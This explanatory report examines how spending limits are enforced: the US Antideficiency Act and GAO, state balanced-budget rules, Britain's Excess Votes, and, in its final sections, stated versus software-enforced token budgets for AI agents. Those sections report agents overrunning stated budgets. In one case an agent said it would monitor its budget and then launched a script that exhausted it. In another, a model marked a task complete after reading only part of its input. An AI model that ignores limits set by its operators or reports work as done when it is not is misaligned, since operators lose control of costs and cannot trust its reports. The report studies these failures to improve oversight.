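Courts can give orders to the executive branch, but only if someone brings a suitable case. A plaintiff needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Standing is hard to show when an agency overspends, because the cost is spread across all taxpayers and the recipients usually welcome the money.

The plaintiff also needs a legal basis for the suit. The Antideficiency Act provides for discipline and prosecution, but no court has settled whether it also gives private citizens a right to enforce it. Super guesses, according to Roll Call, that the Supreme Court would be skeptical. Without such a right, federal employees might at most win an order allowing them to refuse to make improper payments, and the government could then ask someone else to make them.

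Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid this problem by suing under another law. In September 2025 several unions used the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions, to sue over the administration's plans to dismiss federal workers during the shutdown. They argued that carrying out the dismissals would require money Congress had not provided. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. Super doubted that the case would show whether anyone can sue under the Antideficiency Act itself.

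Super notes that the Supreme Court has generally denied Congress standing to sue the executive branch, reasoning that Congress can defend itself by other means. Metzger (2021), in *Taking Appropriations Seriously*, argues that courts should do more to let Congress enforce spending limits, because the executive branch can otherwise violate them with "minimal legal consequences".

A lawsuit can also take too long. In 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, after President Trump had asked for $5.7 billion. He then directed about $6.7 billion from military and Treasury funds to the project. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) recounts that a district court blocked $2.5 billion of this, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while the case continued. An appeals court later found the use of the military money unlawful. President Biden then ended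 the diversions, and the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's rulings without deciding who was right. GAO had concluded that the $2.5 billion transfer was lawful, so stronger powers for GAO would not have stopped it.

### Prosecution by a later administration

A new president could direct the Justice Department to look again at what officials did under the previous one. The five-year period for the military pay of October 15, 2025, would end in October 2030. The next president takes office in January 2029, which would leave about 21 months to investigate and bring charges.

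Judging by past practice, a later administration is unlikely to prosecute. The Biden administration took office two years after the 2018–19 shutdown but prosecuted nobody for the violations GAO had found. Super told Roll Call that this precedent was instructive but perhaps imperfect, because he considered the 2025 violations more serious.

A departing president can also pardon officials, and those who relied on OMB's legal advice would have a plausible defense. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity for official acts, so prosecutors could charge an official who obeyed an unlawful order but probably not the president who gave it. New administrations also have a reason not to prosecute their predecessors' budget officers, since doing so would invite the same treatment of their own officers later.

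### The next appropriation as a sanction

For most of the Act's history, agencies' need for new funding from Congress each year gave them a more practical reason to obey than the fear of prison. Samuel Bagenstos, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that the whole system depends on this need. An agency that ignored Congress's wishes could lose money for its favorite programs or face new restrictions. Its own lawyers and budget officers therefore enforced the rules, and courts seldom had to intervene. GAO's role was to tell Congress which agencies deserved punishment.

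Agencies have even followed instructions that Congress had no power to enforce. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot veto executive decisions except by passing a law. Agencies still asked the appropriations committees for permission before moving money between programs, because those committees would write their next budget.

Bagenstos thinks this system has nearly collapsed. Most of his examples involve presidents refusing to spend money that Congress has provided, rather than overspending, but Congress relies on the same sanction against both. He argues that Congress could have punished the administration when government funding expired in March and September 2025, but did not. Early in 2026 it passed full-year funding for almost every agency, with more detailed instructions but no penalty for ignoring them. Given this, he doubts that officials still fear the next appropriation.

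Party loyalty is part of the explanation. Republicans controlled both houses and were reluctant to punish a Republican president. Democrats could have withheld the votes needed to pass funding bills in the Senate, but during the autumn 2025 shutdown they concentrated on health insurance subsidies.

Bagenstos suggests stronger measures that Congress could write into appropriations:

- cutting the salaries of officials who defy Congress to $1
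- withholding money for the president's priorities until the administration complies with other parts of the law
- funding the government for only a couple of months at a time
- setting the apportionments itself, for example by releasing a quarter of each annual appropriation every three months.

Some of these would face constitutional challenges, especially cuts aimed at named individuals. Pasachoff's milder proposals would require agencies to explain why they disagree with GAO about a violation, and to say whether a violation deserved a criminal investigation. Bagenstos supports them but doubts that more information will help, since Congress already knows about many violations and has not acted.

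Super raises the more basic difficulty that Congress's usual sanction, withholding money, "does not work if the administration is willing to spend money without valid appropriations", as he told Roll Call. If Congress punished the weather office by giving it nothing for running expenses, the president could ignore that limit too by telling the office to use its building account. Bagenstos's salary cuts have the same problem, because they work only if the payroll office obeys them.

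Even if Super is right, the sanction still has some use. In 2025 the administration claimed to have found a lawful appropriation among the Defense Department's other accounts, not that it could spend without one. Congress could make such alternatives harder to find by providing money for shorter periods and narrower purposes. It could also write limits so plainly that officials would have to defy the law openly to exceed them, instead of relying on a doubtful reading. Some officials who will follow an aggressive legal opinion would probably refuse to act without one.

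Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, reports that they were already trying to tighten the wording of the next appropriations bills to stop the president from canceling funds. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, expected the courts to make the final decision. But the Supreme Court has told Congress to use its own powers, so Congress and the courts may each leave the matter to the other.

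### The executive branch's view of its authority

The administration argues that GAO has no authority over the executive branch because GAO belongs to the legislative branch. In January 2021, OMB told the House Budget Committee that GAO's broad view of Congress's spending power infringed on the president's constitutional powers. According to Bagenstos, OMB said during Trump's second term that it would cooperate with GAO's inquiries only when doing so did not impede the president's agenda.

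The Washington Examiner opinion article *The GAO's deep state double standard* cites *Bowsher* to defend this position, arguing that GAO's opinions are only advisory and that GAO has acted as though it could compel the president to obey. The article is right that agencies do not have to accept GAO's conclusions. But *Bowsher* is about who may carry out the law, and it does not make the president's interpretation correct. If GAO cannot bind the president and nobody can bring a case to court, the executive branch judges its own spending.

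OMB's director, Russell Vought, also accuses GAO of partisanship. After GAO ruled against the administration in September 2026, he wrote in a post, quoted in Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), that Congress had "recently attempted to cut their spending because of it". His wording implies that the attempt failed. Bagenstos reports that OMB's leaders had tried to reduce GAO's budget and to limit its power to sue when presidents withhold money. GAO has no comparable power to sue over a violation of the Antideficiency Act.

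### The nomination of an OMB official to lead GAO

On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy director for management, as comptroller general. The next day GAO published its decision rejecting OMB's view of the emergency money. According to Krawzak's *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026), no president had previously chosen a senior OMB official to lead GAO.

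The comptroller general serves for 15 years, longer than any president can serve. By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends candidates. The three previous nominees who came through this process had support from both parties. The commission did not meet before Ueland's nomination. Two former heads of GAO, Gene Dodaro and David Walker, objected that the law requires the commission to send the president at least three names.

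A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO by 8 votes to 7 on December 1, with every Democrat opposed (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". The day before the vote, 540 former GAO employees warned in an open letter that if one party came to see GAO's leadership as partisan, it could easily dismiss even GAO's strongest evidence.

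Republicans were trying to confirm as many nominees as possible before losing their majority. But Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept Ueland out of a planned group vote, so the Senate would have to consider him separately (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a bipartisan selection process under a Democratic majority (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

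If confirmed as comptroller general, Ueland, one of OMB's leaders, would oversee GAO's decisions on whether OMB's advice led agencies to break the law. He might prove independent, and his long term would protect him from pressure by later presidents. But GAO's only real power over an overspending agency is to publish a finding that people believe. Congress would find it hard to replace him early, because removing a comptroller general requires impeachment or a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

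## Whether outside enforcement changes spending

The Antideficiency Act covers almost every federal agency, so nobody can compare agencies under the Act with similar agencies outside it. The US states offer a better comparison, because they limit their own deficits in different ways and leave enforcement to different kinds of court. Britain shows how a limit works without criminal penalties, because Parliament relies on publicity to restrain government departments.

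### Why officials expect a rescue

In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies. When a firm lost money, the state usually covered the loss with a subsidy, a tax break or an easy loan, so managers had little reason to control costs. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland applied the idea to other bodies with a backer that might rescue them, such as banks and local governments. Managers who count on a rescue tend to overspend, even if they have never needed one.

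The coercive deficiencies of the nineteenth century fit this description. Suppose Congress has refused to fund a $600,000 radar for the weather office because it thinks the radar is worth only $500,000. An official with $300,000 left to commit signs the contract anyway. The money runs out when the radar is half built and useless, and the office asks Congress for the other $300,000.

| What happens | Public money spent | Value of the radar | Net result |
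|---|---|---|---|
| The official never signs | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The official signs and Congress refuses to pay more | $300,000 | $0 | –$300,000 |
| The official signs and Congress pays the rest | $600,000 | $500,000 | –$100,000 |

Congress does best if the official never signs, so it announces in advance that it will not pay for overruns. But once the office has spent $300,000, Congress loses $300,000 if it refuses to pay for the overrun and only $100,000 if it pays. The official can work this out before signing, so the announcement has no effect.

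The announcement is hard to believe because Congress can waive its own limit and gains $200,000 by doing so. A refusal would be believable if a waiver took more trouble than the $200,000 was worth, for instance if it required a constitutional amendment or another body's consent. Otherwise, someone has to stop the official from signing. The Antideficiency Act is meant to do this through penalties for the official, but Congress can still pay afterward. An appropriation is therefore an outside limit on an agency, while Congress's own total is closer to an internal budget.

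### Balanced-budget rules in the states

Every state except Vermont restricts deficits in its general fund, which pays for most of its day-to-day operations. These rules limit borrowing instead of spending, but a state that cannot borrow has to cut spending or raise taxes when money runs short. Some states require only that the governor or legislature plan a balanced budget. Others also require the budget to balance at the end of the year. The rule may be in the state's constitution or an ordinary statute, and the judges who enforce it may be elected by voters or appointed by politicians.

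Bohn and Inman (1996), in *Balanced Budget Rules and Public Deficits*, used these differences to compare the budgets of 47 states from 1970 to 1991. They found that a rule significantly improved a state's general fund balance if it applied at the end of the year, was in the constitution, and had an independently elected supreme court to enforce it. Rules that lacked any of these features did not significantly restrain deficits.

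Inman estimated the size of the differences in a companion paper, *Do Balanced Budget Rules Work?* (1996). The figures below come from a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, *Balanced Budget Rules Work Only if Strictly Interpreted and Enforced* (1997).

| Comparison | Average difference in the yearly balance, per resident |
|---|---|
| States that may not carry a deficit into the next year, against other states | $100 |
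| No-carryover rule in the constitution, against one in a statute | $55 |
| Elected supreme court, against an appointed one | $96 |

The $100 was about 6 percent of the average state budget. A no-carryover rule also reduced the chance of ending a year in deficit from one in four to one in ten. Almost all of the improvement came from spending restraint. States put about $80 of the $100 into reserves for bad years.

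The difference between elected and appointed courts is almost as large as the average effect of a no-carryover rule. Inman's explanation is that elected judges are more independent of the politicians who write the budget. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only 21 states with elected courts and 15 with appointed ones, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Elected judges might also enforce the rule strictly because the voters they depend on dislike deficits. The estimate for constitutional rules is even more tentative.

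The courts' role is also unclear. *Budget Institutions and Fiscal Policy in the U.S. States*, a survey of this research, notes that state rules lack formal enforcement mechanisms and often permit short-term borrowing. Judges did not check each payment, so if the courts made a difference, it was probably because legislators expected to lose a lawsuit.

### How states respond to a shortfall

A state's average balance depends on many things besides its rules, such as its wealth and its voters' attitudes. *State Responses to Fiscal Crises* (Poterba, 1994) instead examines how states responded to budget shortfalls. It covers 27 states with annual budgets during fiscal 1988 to 1992, when a recession and rising health and prison costs left many of them short of money.

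Poterba calculated how far each state's finances had departed from its forecast, adding back any spending cuts and tax increases made during the year. Otherwise, a state that fixed a shortfall would appear never to have had one. He used an existing index to measure how strict each state's rules were. For every $100 of unexpected deficit, states with strict rules cut spending by $44 within the year, while states with weak rules cut it by $17.

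With tax increases for the following year included, states with strict rules covered more than the whole shortfall, and states with weak rules covered about $79 of every $100. Poterba found no sign that the strictness of the rules affected taxes, so the difference seems to come from spending.

Only four of the 27 states had weak rules, which gives at most 20 yearly observations to estimate their response. States also adjusted faster when one party controlled both the governorship and the legislature, and they made smaller spending cuts and tax increases in years with an election for governor. Poterba's index measured how strict the rules were without distinguishing who enforced them, so the study is better evidence for strict limits than for outside enforcement.

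### Whether thrifty states choose strict rules

Poterba raises the main objection to such studies. Voters who want low spending may also be the ones who adopt strict rules, in which case their states would spend less even without the rules. Measuring how states respond to unexpected shortfalls avoids part of this problem, and no state adopted its rule in response to the shortfalls in the study. But voters who dislike deficits may also demand quicker cuts when a deficit appears, so the objection still partly applies.

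In *Fiscal Rules, What Does the American Experience Tell Us?*, Lutz and Follette (2012) tested whether strict rules change what states do or merely reflect a dislike of debt. If they only reflected that dislike, states with strict rules should have low debt at both the state and local levels. Instead, higher local debt offset part of the difference in state debt. This suggests that the rules themselves changed what states did, but also that some borrowing moved to local governments that the state rules did not cover.

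Researchers disagree about how much states shift deficits out of the general fund. Bohn and Inman found little evidence that states pushed deficits into their other accounts, perhaps because those accounts usually have their own balanced-budget rules. But *The Behavior of U.S. States Debts and Deficits* cites a 2002 study by Chaney, Copley and Stone, who found that states under budget stress underfund their pensions. It also cites Sørensen, Wu and Yosha (2001), who found that states still manage to smooth out shocks to income, which would be difficult if the rules left them no room to borrow or save. Strict rules therefore probably restrain spending, but by less than the general fund figures imply.

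### When Congress limited itself

Congress tried a similar rule in its 1985 deficit law, which set yearly targets to bring the federal deficit to zero by 1991, with automatic cuts if the forecast deficit was too high. The table gives some of the targets, in billions of dollars, from Lutz and Follette.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
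| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

Congress raised the deficit targets in 1987, when it seemed unable to meet the following year's, and abandoned them in 1990, when meeting them again became difficult. The rule also applied to forecast deficits, so the government could comply by making optimistic forecasts. The president's budget for 1991 showed a deficit just below the limit, largely because of unrealistic assumptions. State rules that cover only the planned budget have the same weakness.

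Lutz and Follette found no clear evidence that the targets made policy tighter. Other economists, including Hahm and Auerbach, found that Congress did more to reduce deficits while the targets were in force. But Congress might have set the targets because it already wanted lower deficits, in which case it would have cut deficits anyway.

Lutz and Follette think state rules work better mainly because most are in constitutions, which legislatures cannot easily change. This fits the radar example, since a legislature that can easily waive its limit usually will. However, the comparison between state and federal rules is imperfect because the federal government can borrow much more easily than a state can.

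Inman argues that an effective deficit rule must apply to actual results, rest on a constitution, be difficult to amend, and have an independent enforcer with significant sanctions. Inman meant these conditions for whole governments, but they also help explain where the Antideficiency Act is weak. An agency's limit applies to its actual commitments and rests on the Appropriations Clause, and the agency cannot amend it, but the limit lacks an independent enforcer with significant sanctions.

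### Britain's Excess Votes

In Britain, Parliament sets each department's spending limits and the activities they cover. A department can ask for a change once during the year, usually near the end. If it still breaches a limit, it must ask Parliament to approve the excess afterward through an Excess Vote.

HM Treasury's *Statement of Excesses 2024-25* (2026) explains the procedure. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), examines every department's accounts. If there is a breach, the auditor reports on it and qualifies the accounts concerned, which is a public statement that something is wrong with them. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee considers the reasons for the breach and reports whether it objects to providing the money. If it doesn't object, the House votes without debate. Even a department with enough savings to cover the whole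 excess has to request a token £1,000, so it cannot settle the matter privately.

The House of Commons approved excesses of £219,401,000 for the year ending in March 2024, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. About £219 million of this came from the Department for Business and Trade. Beyond the Vote (2025), which summarizes parliamentary documents, reports that the overspending followed a ministerial decision on March 13, 2024, when it was too late for the department to change its limit. The excess was about 0.02 percent of UK public sector spending on public services that year.

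The next year's excesses were almost 12 times as large, at £2,566,041,000, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The House of Lords accounted for £1,524,000 of this. Its staff had remeasured three properties and found less floor space than they expected, which reduced the properties' value and took the House over its £2.5 million limit for such costs. The reduction counted towards the limit because British spending limits also cover some losses that involve no payment.

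The other £2,564,517,000 came from the Ministry of Defence, which had left liabilities out of its previous year's accounts. Some were for personal injury claims, including hearing loss caused by noise, and others were for resettling Afghans, including people whose personal information the ministry had leaked in February 2022. According to the NAO's *Spending watchdog issues qualified opinions on Ministry of Defence accounts*, the ministry did not tell the auditor about the leak until July 2025, when a court lifted an order that had kept it secret. As with the SEC's leases, a large commitment had not been counted, and the outside auditor could not challenge the omission because nobody had disclosed it.

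The Public Accounts Committee's *Excess Votes 2024-25* (2026), published on February 23, 2026, recommended that Parliament provide the money and gave the ministry a month to explain how it would keep the auditor informed in future. The House approved the money on March 4, and it became law on March 18. The ministry sent its explanation two days later, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026). The committee questioned ministry officials about the accounts on March 23, in a hearing that Beyond the Vote summarizes. By then, Parliament could no longer withhold the money to get better answers.

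The vote itself is a weak sanction, because refusing it would rarely make sense once the department has incurred the cost, as in the radar example. Departments still do not seem to overspend on purpose in the hope of an Excess Vote. The three cases arose from a late decision, a revaluation and missing liabilities. Departments may be careful because they dislike the publicity. But they can also often avoid a breach by asking for a higher limit before the year ends, so a small number of Excess Votes is weak evidence of restraint.

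The Excess Vote procedure imposes no fine or prison term on the officials responsible. The American system differs little in practice, since its criminal penalty has gone unused and the main consequence for agencies in both countries is embarrassment. Britain reports breaches faster. The committee reported on both of the 2024–25 breaches within 11 months of the end of the financial year, although the ministry's liabilities belonged in the previous year's accounts. The median American report in fiscal 2025 took 2.9 years. Britain is probably faster because an outside auditor checks every department each year, while the United States leaves most agencies to investigate themselves.

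Embarrassment can prompt small improvements. The House of Lords, for example, now consults its property valuers earlier and more often. It is too early to tell whether embarrassment has changed the Ministry of Defence. Forces News' *Military must live within its means, Defence Secretary says* reports that in October 2026 the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, spoke of "routine overspending" at the ministry. He was talking about its current budget, not the missing liabilities.

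### Spending in the last week of the year

A firm limit can also lead to waste if it has an expiry date. Suppose the weather office has $100,000 left on September 25. It wants to put the money toward a $150,000 radar upgrade next spring, but it can't make new commitments with the money after September 30. So it orders new office chairs, which are less useful than the upgrade but better than nothing.

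In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of it. The last week therefore accounts for about 9 percent of the year's contract spending, compared with about 2 percent if agencies spent evenly.

A year-end surge in spending does not prove waste, because a cautious official might hold some money back for emergencies and spend it sensibly when none occur. The quality of the purchases is better evidence. In a 2013 version of the study, Liebman and Mahoney found that year-end information technology projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a quality rating below the central value.

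One federal agency that could keep unused technology money for the following year had neither a year-end surge in technology spending nor a drop in its quality. This supports the view that the deadline causes the waste, though a single agency might be unusual in other ways. The same study used a model of spending decisions to estimate that letting agencies carry money over could increase the benefit from their spending by up to 13 percent, and that partial versions would achieve much of the gain.

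Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that letting agencies carry money over would give Congress less control and might let officials put off decisions, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. They think the gains are worth it as long as Congress doesn't take the saved money or cut later budgets because of it. Agencies would have reason to doubt that Congress would leave their savings alone, since it took back the AmeriCorps fund's apparent surplus shortly before the fund ran short.

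### What an outside enforcer adds

The evidence most clearly links outside enforcement to whether a limit survives once it becomes painful. Congress set deficit targets with exact figures, dates and automatic cuts, but changed the targets when meeting them became painful. Year-end rules in state constitutions had a significant effect only where judges did not owe their jobs to the politicians they were restraining. Neither comparison is an experiment, but together they cast doubt on whether a clear limit is enough when the spender can waive it.

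Outside enforcement also seems to reveal breaches sooner, though the evidence is a comparison of two countries that count spending differently. The Ministry of Defence case suggests that this benefit depends on whether auditors can see the spender's commitments without waiting for the spender to report them.

Clear, strict limits may be enough to speed up spending cuts after a shortfall, since Poterba's results do not depend on who enforced the rules. The year-end spending surge comes from the expiry date, and a company that takes back its divisions' unspent budgets creates the same incentive. Outside enforcement can make the surge harder to avoid because the agency cannot extend the deadline itself.

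The state rules appear to work through the threat of a court ruling, and Britain relies on auditors and publicity. None of this research shows that officials must fear prison before they will obey a limit. It is harder to tell how much any of these enforcers adds to a limit's effect, because governments that change the enforcer usually change the limit too. Experiments on AI agents can change the enforcer while keeping the limit the same.

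## Stated and enforced budgets for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in rounds. In each round it reads the record of its work so far, then either answers or calls a tool, such as one that searches the web, tests a program or places an order. Providers charge for the tokens it uses, which are the short pieces of text that models read and write. Its tools may also charge fees, and an agent with a payment card can buy things.

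An agent's token use grows faster than its record because the agent rereads the record in every round. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens in each round. It reads 2,000 tokens in the first round and 11,000 in the tenth. After ten rounds it has read 65,000 tokens in total, although the record is only 12,000 tokens long.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software repairs four times each. On average, a model's most expensive attempt at a repair used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and sometimes thirty times as many. For the model they studied most closely, rereading was the largest cost, even though providers discount text that a model has already read. When asked to predict their own token use, all the models tended to underestimate it.

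### Telling an agent its limit and enforcing it

An operator can tell an agent its limit and leave it to stop by itself. Anthropic's guide *Task budgets* describes a feature of this kind for its Claude models. The feature shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, but the guide calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap". The model may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing.

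Alternatively, separate software can count the spending and block the agent's next call. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates this with another Anthropic feature. An agent researching a software market had a cap of $0.10, and the platform paused it at $0.12. The platform checks the total between requests, so the request that exceeds the cap still finishes. The operator then raised the cap to $5, and the agent completed its report for $1.83. This cap counts only token costs, so it would not stop an agent from overspending on a payment card.

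A stated budget works much like an internal budget because the agent must stay within it on its own, even if someone else chose the amount. An enforced cap operates outside the agent, though usually still within the company that runs it.

### An experiment with a placebo

Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, kept the limit the same and varied whether the agent was told about it and whether software enforced it. They made 5,835 runs, including those used to set the caps, with two open models. The main model was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder.

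The agent received a short Python program with a bug and sent back a corrected version. Software ran hidden tests on that version and reported only how many it passed. The agent could try up to ten times.

The medium cap was meant to cover about two attempts, which came to 1,532 tokens on the larger set of 136 tasks. Before each call, the software added the tokens already used, the tokens the model would have to read and 512 tokens for its reply. If an agent had used 500 tokens and the next call required it to read 600, the total would be 1,612, which is over the cap, so the software would block the call.

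Each row below covers 544 runs, four for each task.

| Condition | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Limit enforced without telling the agent | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Limit enforced, with an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

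Agents that knew the limit but did not have to obey it used six times the stated amount, only 8 percent less than agents with no limit. Even this reduction may not reflect restraint. A hidden safety stop at 40,000 tokens ended 136 runs with no limit and 121 with a stated limit. The 15 additional runs, at nearly 40,000 tokens each, would add about 1,100 tokens to the no-limit average, more than the entire difference between the two groups.

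Enforcement cut token use by 94 percent, but it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, or about 109 runs. Some of the failed runs would presumably have succeeded with another attempt. On the smaller set of tasks, the success rate rose from 63 percent with a cap of about one attempt to 71 percent with two and 82 percent with four.

The unrelated sentence, used as a placebo, said that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations and did not mention a budget. Telling agents about the enforced cap raised success from 53.5 to 57.9 percent, but the placebo raised it to 60.7 percent, so the increase is not evidence that knowing the cap helped. Success was 2.8 points lower with the stated cap than with the placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference from –6.2 to +0.7. A countdown after each attempt did no better than an unrelated message in the same place.

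Nobody knows why the placebo helped. Nabi and colleagues think any extra sentence might change the model's behavior, but they tested only one, and it mentioned an evaluation, which may have affected the result.

The experiment is good evidence that enforcing the budget, rather than announcing it, reduced spending here, but the setting was narrow. Both models were small by current standards, and the second, with 4 billion parameters, solved 11 percent of its tasks without a cap and none with a cap. The tasks were repairs to single functions. An agent with only two attempts has little to plan, so knowing the budget could have helped it very little.

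The stated limit was also unlikely to work when nothing enforced it. The sentence gave the budget but did not tell the agent to stop there, and apparently an agent could give up only by sending three replies without any code. A larger model with a clear way to stop might behave differently. Anthropic warns that its models may refuse a task or stop early if the stated budget is plainly too small, which suggests that the budget has some effect on them.

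Agents might also follow some limits more easily than others. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain. An agent can count tool calls exactly but can only guess how many tokens its next step will take. For the same reason, Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds.

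### Agents' estimates of what they still need

Knowing how much of its budget is left helps an agent little if it misjudges how much the remaining work will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models solved box-pushing puzzles, searched for answers to questions, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage.

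Each model first worked without a budget limit while the researchers recorded the run. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or answer that it could no longer finish within the budget. If a run took 2,000 tokens in all and the model had used 1,200, the correct answer was 800, so a range of 300 to 500 was too optimistic.

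The ranges were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task. Models that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at estimating how much of the budget they would need. The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted more than 70 percent of the time that they could finish after using 60 percent of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

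The models' warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the model predicted that success was impossible. This would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2, which also had the highest false alarm rate, wrongly predicting failure at 6.6 percent of the points tested in successful runs. They would have been smallest for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a false alarm rate of 2.2 percent.

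The real savings would be smaller because the estimates use tokens too. The researchers asked for the estimates outside the recorded runs to count those tokens separately. Bai and colleagues found that predicting a task's token use took GPT-5.2 less than 6 percent of the tokens needed to do the task, but took two older Claude models more than twice as many tokens as the task.

Training can correct part of the problem. A small Qwen model correctly judged whether it could still finish a puzzle 25.5 percent of the time before training and about 90 percent afterward. Its estimated ranges for how much it would use remained poor, and even with further training they contained the actual amount only 47 percent of the time. It may therefore be easier to train an agent to recognize when to give up than to estimate how much budget to request.

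Some newer models also have trouble staying within a budget. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to process millions of items, such as product listings, within limits of 5 million tokens and ten hours. Using the model on every item would have taken far too many tokens, so the agent had to build something that used fewer, such as a small program. It could check its remaining tokens at any time, and it was warned in its instructions that the run would end when they ran out.

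The software stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token limit, and eight of these had not produced the required file. In one of the eight, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would monitor the budget. It then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the tokens ran out soon afterward. The agent had an accurate balance available, but the script using the tokens evidently did not stop in time.

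When the researchers repeated the 21 runs without the forced stop, some results improved greatly. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Other agents had failed for reasons unrelated to the cap. One Gemini model read the first 49 lines of its file, treated them as the whole file and marked the task complete with almost all of its budget unused.

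None of these experiments tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Those models may keep count better, but relying on that without testing them would be unwise.

### A catalogue of budget overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected reports of overruns from people using or building agents. He looked at agent software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a measure of popularity, and that either offered some kind of cost limit or had a user complaint about runaway spending. He then searched the projects' public reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

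He kept 110 of 167 candidates, from 21 projects. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns. Most of the rest were requests for budget controls or developers' admissions that such controls were missing. The largest reported loss was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's Claude Code lost $235 in four days.

The most common types among all 110 entries were:

- agents that kept retrying a failed step (27)
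- costs that users could not properly see (22)
- records that grew until each call became very expensive (13)
- stored data that grew in a similar way (13)
- software with no overall budget control (12)
- agents that passed work to several sub-agents, which together overspent (11).

These counts are rough. A second person sorted the entries and agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The two agreed much more closely, at 0.84, on whether an entry was a bug report, a feature request or something else.

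The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Khan searched for projects with budget problems. He also found no case of anyone preventing an overrun before a user paid. This is weak evidence that existing controls fail, since users rarely report overruns that were prevented.

### How three sub-agents overspent one budget

Khan reproduced the last type of failure with three sub-agents that shared a cap of 60 units, where one unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent had to make one model call. The software estimated that a call would cost 31 units, but each call actually cost 23.

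In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the shared total before its call and recorded the cost afterward:

1. The first sub-agent sees that nobody has spent anything. Its estimate of 31 is below 60, so it makes its call and waits for the answer.
2. The second checks while the first is still waiting. The total is still zero, so it makes its call too.
3. The third does the same.
4. The answers arrive, and each sub-agent records 23 units. The total rises to 23, then 46, then 69, which is 9 over the cap.

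Each sub-agent's check was correct when it was made, but the total was wrong because it left out calls other sub-agents had already started, much as the National Guard's count left out bonuses its units had already promised.

A lock solves this by letting only one sub-agent use the counter at a time. The first sub-agent reserves 31 units before making its call. The second also needs 31, which would bring the total to 62, so the software refuses it and the third for the same reason. When the first call finishes, the software records the 23 units it actually used and releases the other 8.

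Khan also tried dividing the cap into equal shares. He ran each arrangement 30 times.

| Arrangement | Cap | Sub-agents allowed to call | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A second locked counter, written in a different programming language, also never exceeded the cap. Khan set the model to answer almost identically every time, so the 30 runs are closer to one repeated demonstration than to 30 independent tests. They show how the error works but not how often it happens in practice. With a cap of 69 or more, the faulty version would have stayed within the limit by luck.

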